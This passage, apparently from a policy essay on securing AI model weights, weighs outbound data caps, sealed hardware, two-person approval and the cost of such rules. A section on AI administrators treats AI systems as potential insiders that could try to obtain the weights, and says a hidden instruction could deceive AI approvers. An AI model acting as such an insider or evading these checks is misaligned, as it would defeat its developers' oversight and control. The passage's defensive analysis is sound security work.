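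Limits on outbound data work because the weights are so large, and they don't depend on anybody paying attention. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte of results a month, and at most 50 accounts have such a quota. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But a thief doesn't need a perfect copy, and RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) gives further reason to leave a wide margin. On RAND's assumption, one researcher would still need about eight years, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The developer therefore also needs a cap on the total. RAND suggests less than 1 percent of the weights a year, which is far less than the 50 quotas in its example would allow.

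A public service can't operate under such a cap. If it sends 100 million two-kilobyte answers a day, 200 gigabytes leave daily, and someone who managed to hide a one-terabyte model in that stream could take it out in five days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving the server match a request that came in, and that developers check the identity of privileged users. A thief would then have to send requests, which someone can trace.

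RAND reports a heated debate about these limits, with some experts calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The harm depends on how strict the limits are. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce them around the systems that hold the most sensitive models, so that they work even if nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. They concede in the draft that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which could cost a developer far more than any approval system. Someone would also have to carry the disks, and sending one person alone would leave the same gap as the Navy's rule did.

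The most ambitious alternative is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, so an administrator can run the machine without being able to read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in 2024 the technology wasn't ready for full use. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attack.

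*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that the company OPAQUE published for use with such chips. It releases the decryption key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software on approved hardware. OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on real chips, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The system also can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted that chip's signing key.

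Sealed hardware wouldn't make the two-person rule obsolete, because someone still has to decide which software to approve. A dishonest engineer who could approve software alone could defeat the design by approving a program that prints out the weights. So could a dishonest person with sole control of the outbound limit or the access list. These decisions are rare enough that a developer can have two people make them slowly.

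The order in which a developer adds safeguards affects whether the rule is worth having. Suppose a short list and outbound limits have already cut the yearly chance of theft from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. With b at 0.1, the rule would then remove 0.072 percentage points. At a loss of $1 billion and a factor of 3, that reduction justifies spending $1.33 million but not $4.7 million. A developer with good technical limits should therefore require fewer approvals. A developer without them needs the rule more, but thieves can also get around it more easily.

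### Friends and distant approvers

If only 20 people may copy the weights, most of them will know one another well, and they may have worked through the same nights before a release. That familiarity makes it harder to refuse a request and can make a favor seem too small to question. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. American prosecutors said that a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge at the office so that the engineer would appear to be there while he was in China.

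An approver from another team would be less tempted to do the requester a favor but might not understand the request. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a close colleague has a 5 percent chance of colluding and, if honest, a 20 percent chance of missing a bad request. The colleague would let through 24 percent of bad requests. An outside approver with a 0.1 percent chance of colluding and a 40 percent chance of missing a bad request would let through about 40 percent. On these numbers the colleague is the better check. Requiring both to approve would let through about 10 percent if they judge independently. The second approval seems worth the trouble for an export but not for a daily request.

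Remote approval makes it easier to find an approver who doesn't know the requester, since software can choose someone at random from any office. It also makes coercion harder. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank held hostages from two households in the same region, and doing this on two continents at once would take a much larger operation. But a distant approver sees only what is on the screen, as Bybit's signers did, and so needs a second, independent view of the request. Remote approval also can't replace a partner in the machine hall, where someone could remove a disk or attach a device.

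### When the administrator is an AI

AI systems increasingly do the work of administrators, and they can make requests much faster than people can. An agent that made one request a minute would make 525,600 a year. If a person spent ten minutes on each, approving them would take 87,600 hours, the work of about 44 full-time people. Developers will be tempted to let another AI approve the requests.

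Two copies of the same model would be poor checks on each other because they have the same blind spots, and a hidden instruction that deceives one will probably deceive the other. If AI systems are themselves potential insiders, as Thiergart argued, an AI shouldn't count as either of the two people needed to approve an export or a change in access rights. Thiergart and colleagues would limit the problem by having AI systems run research experiments on confined machines outside the area that holds the weights, so the systems would have no routine reason to request the weights.

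An AI reviewer could still help alongside the two people. It could compare a program with the stated reason for running it and flag a supposed accuracy test that also writes a large file. If the AI and the human approver each miss 20 percent of bad requests independently, 4 percent get past both. If the human stops reading whenever the AI finds nothing, 20 percent get through, and the behavior of crews in Skitka's flight simulations suggests that people do rely on machines this way. Having the human record a decision before seeing the AI's would help.

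Developers could also let an AI approve routine requests and send only unusual ones to people. If it approved 90 percent, the cost of handling requests would fall from $1.33 million to about $133,000. But an insider could then bypass human review by making a theft look routine. Approval by AI alone seems acceptable for harmless tasks such as restarting a server, but a bad idea for anything that could move the weights.

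### The case that it isn't worth it

A skeptical research director could make a strong argument against the rule. Serious attackers will go around the approver, who will click "yes" without reading after a few hundred honest requests. Researchers will wait for approval while a competitor without the rule moves ahead. The weights also may not be the most valuable secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that someone can pass on some of the ideas behind a model in a brief conversation, or pick them up from a screen. Requiring approval for access to weights would not prevent either. And if rivals will soon publish models that are nearly as good, a stolen model loses much of its value within months.

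Most of this argument holds against a rule that covers everything, but it is weaker against a rule that covers only the rare operations. Suppose exports, unusual decryptions and changes in access rights add up to 1,000 requests a year. At 20 minutes each, they would cost about $67,000, and hardly any researchers would have to wait for them. With a loss of $1 billion and a factor of 3, this narrow rule is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 0.0022 percentage points. Even with b at 0.9, it is worth having if the chance of theft without it is more than about 1 in 3,600 a year. Building the software would raise that threshold, but a company that already has an approval system for other data could reuse most of it.

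The narrow rule also makes approvers more likely to stay alert, because together they would see only about four requests each working day, all of them important. It makes monitoring easier too. If every export of the weights requires a recorded approval, any large transfer without one should trigger an alarm, whoever started it.

Ideas do leak, but someone who overhears how a developer trained its model still needs the data, the computers and months of work, while someone with the weights needs only enough computers to run them. Thiergart responded to the point about rivals catching up by saying that close competition would give states more reason to sabotage one another's models. Requiring a second person to review changes to the training software would help protect against sabotage, even if the weights were no longer worth stealing.
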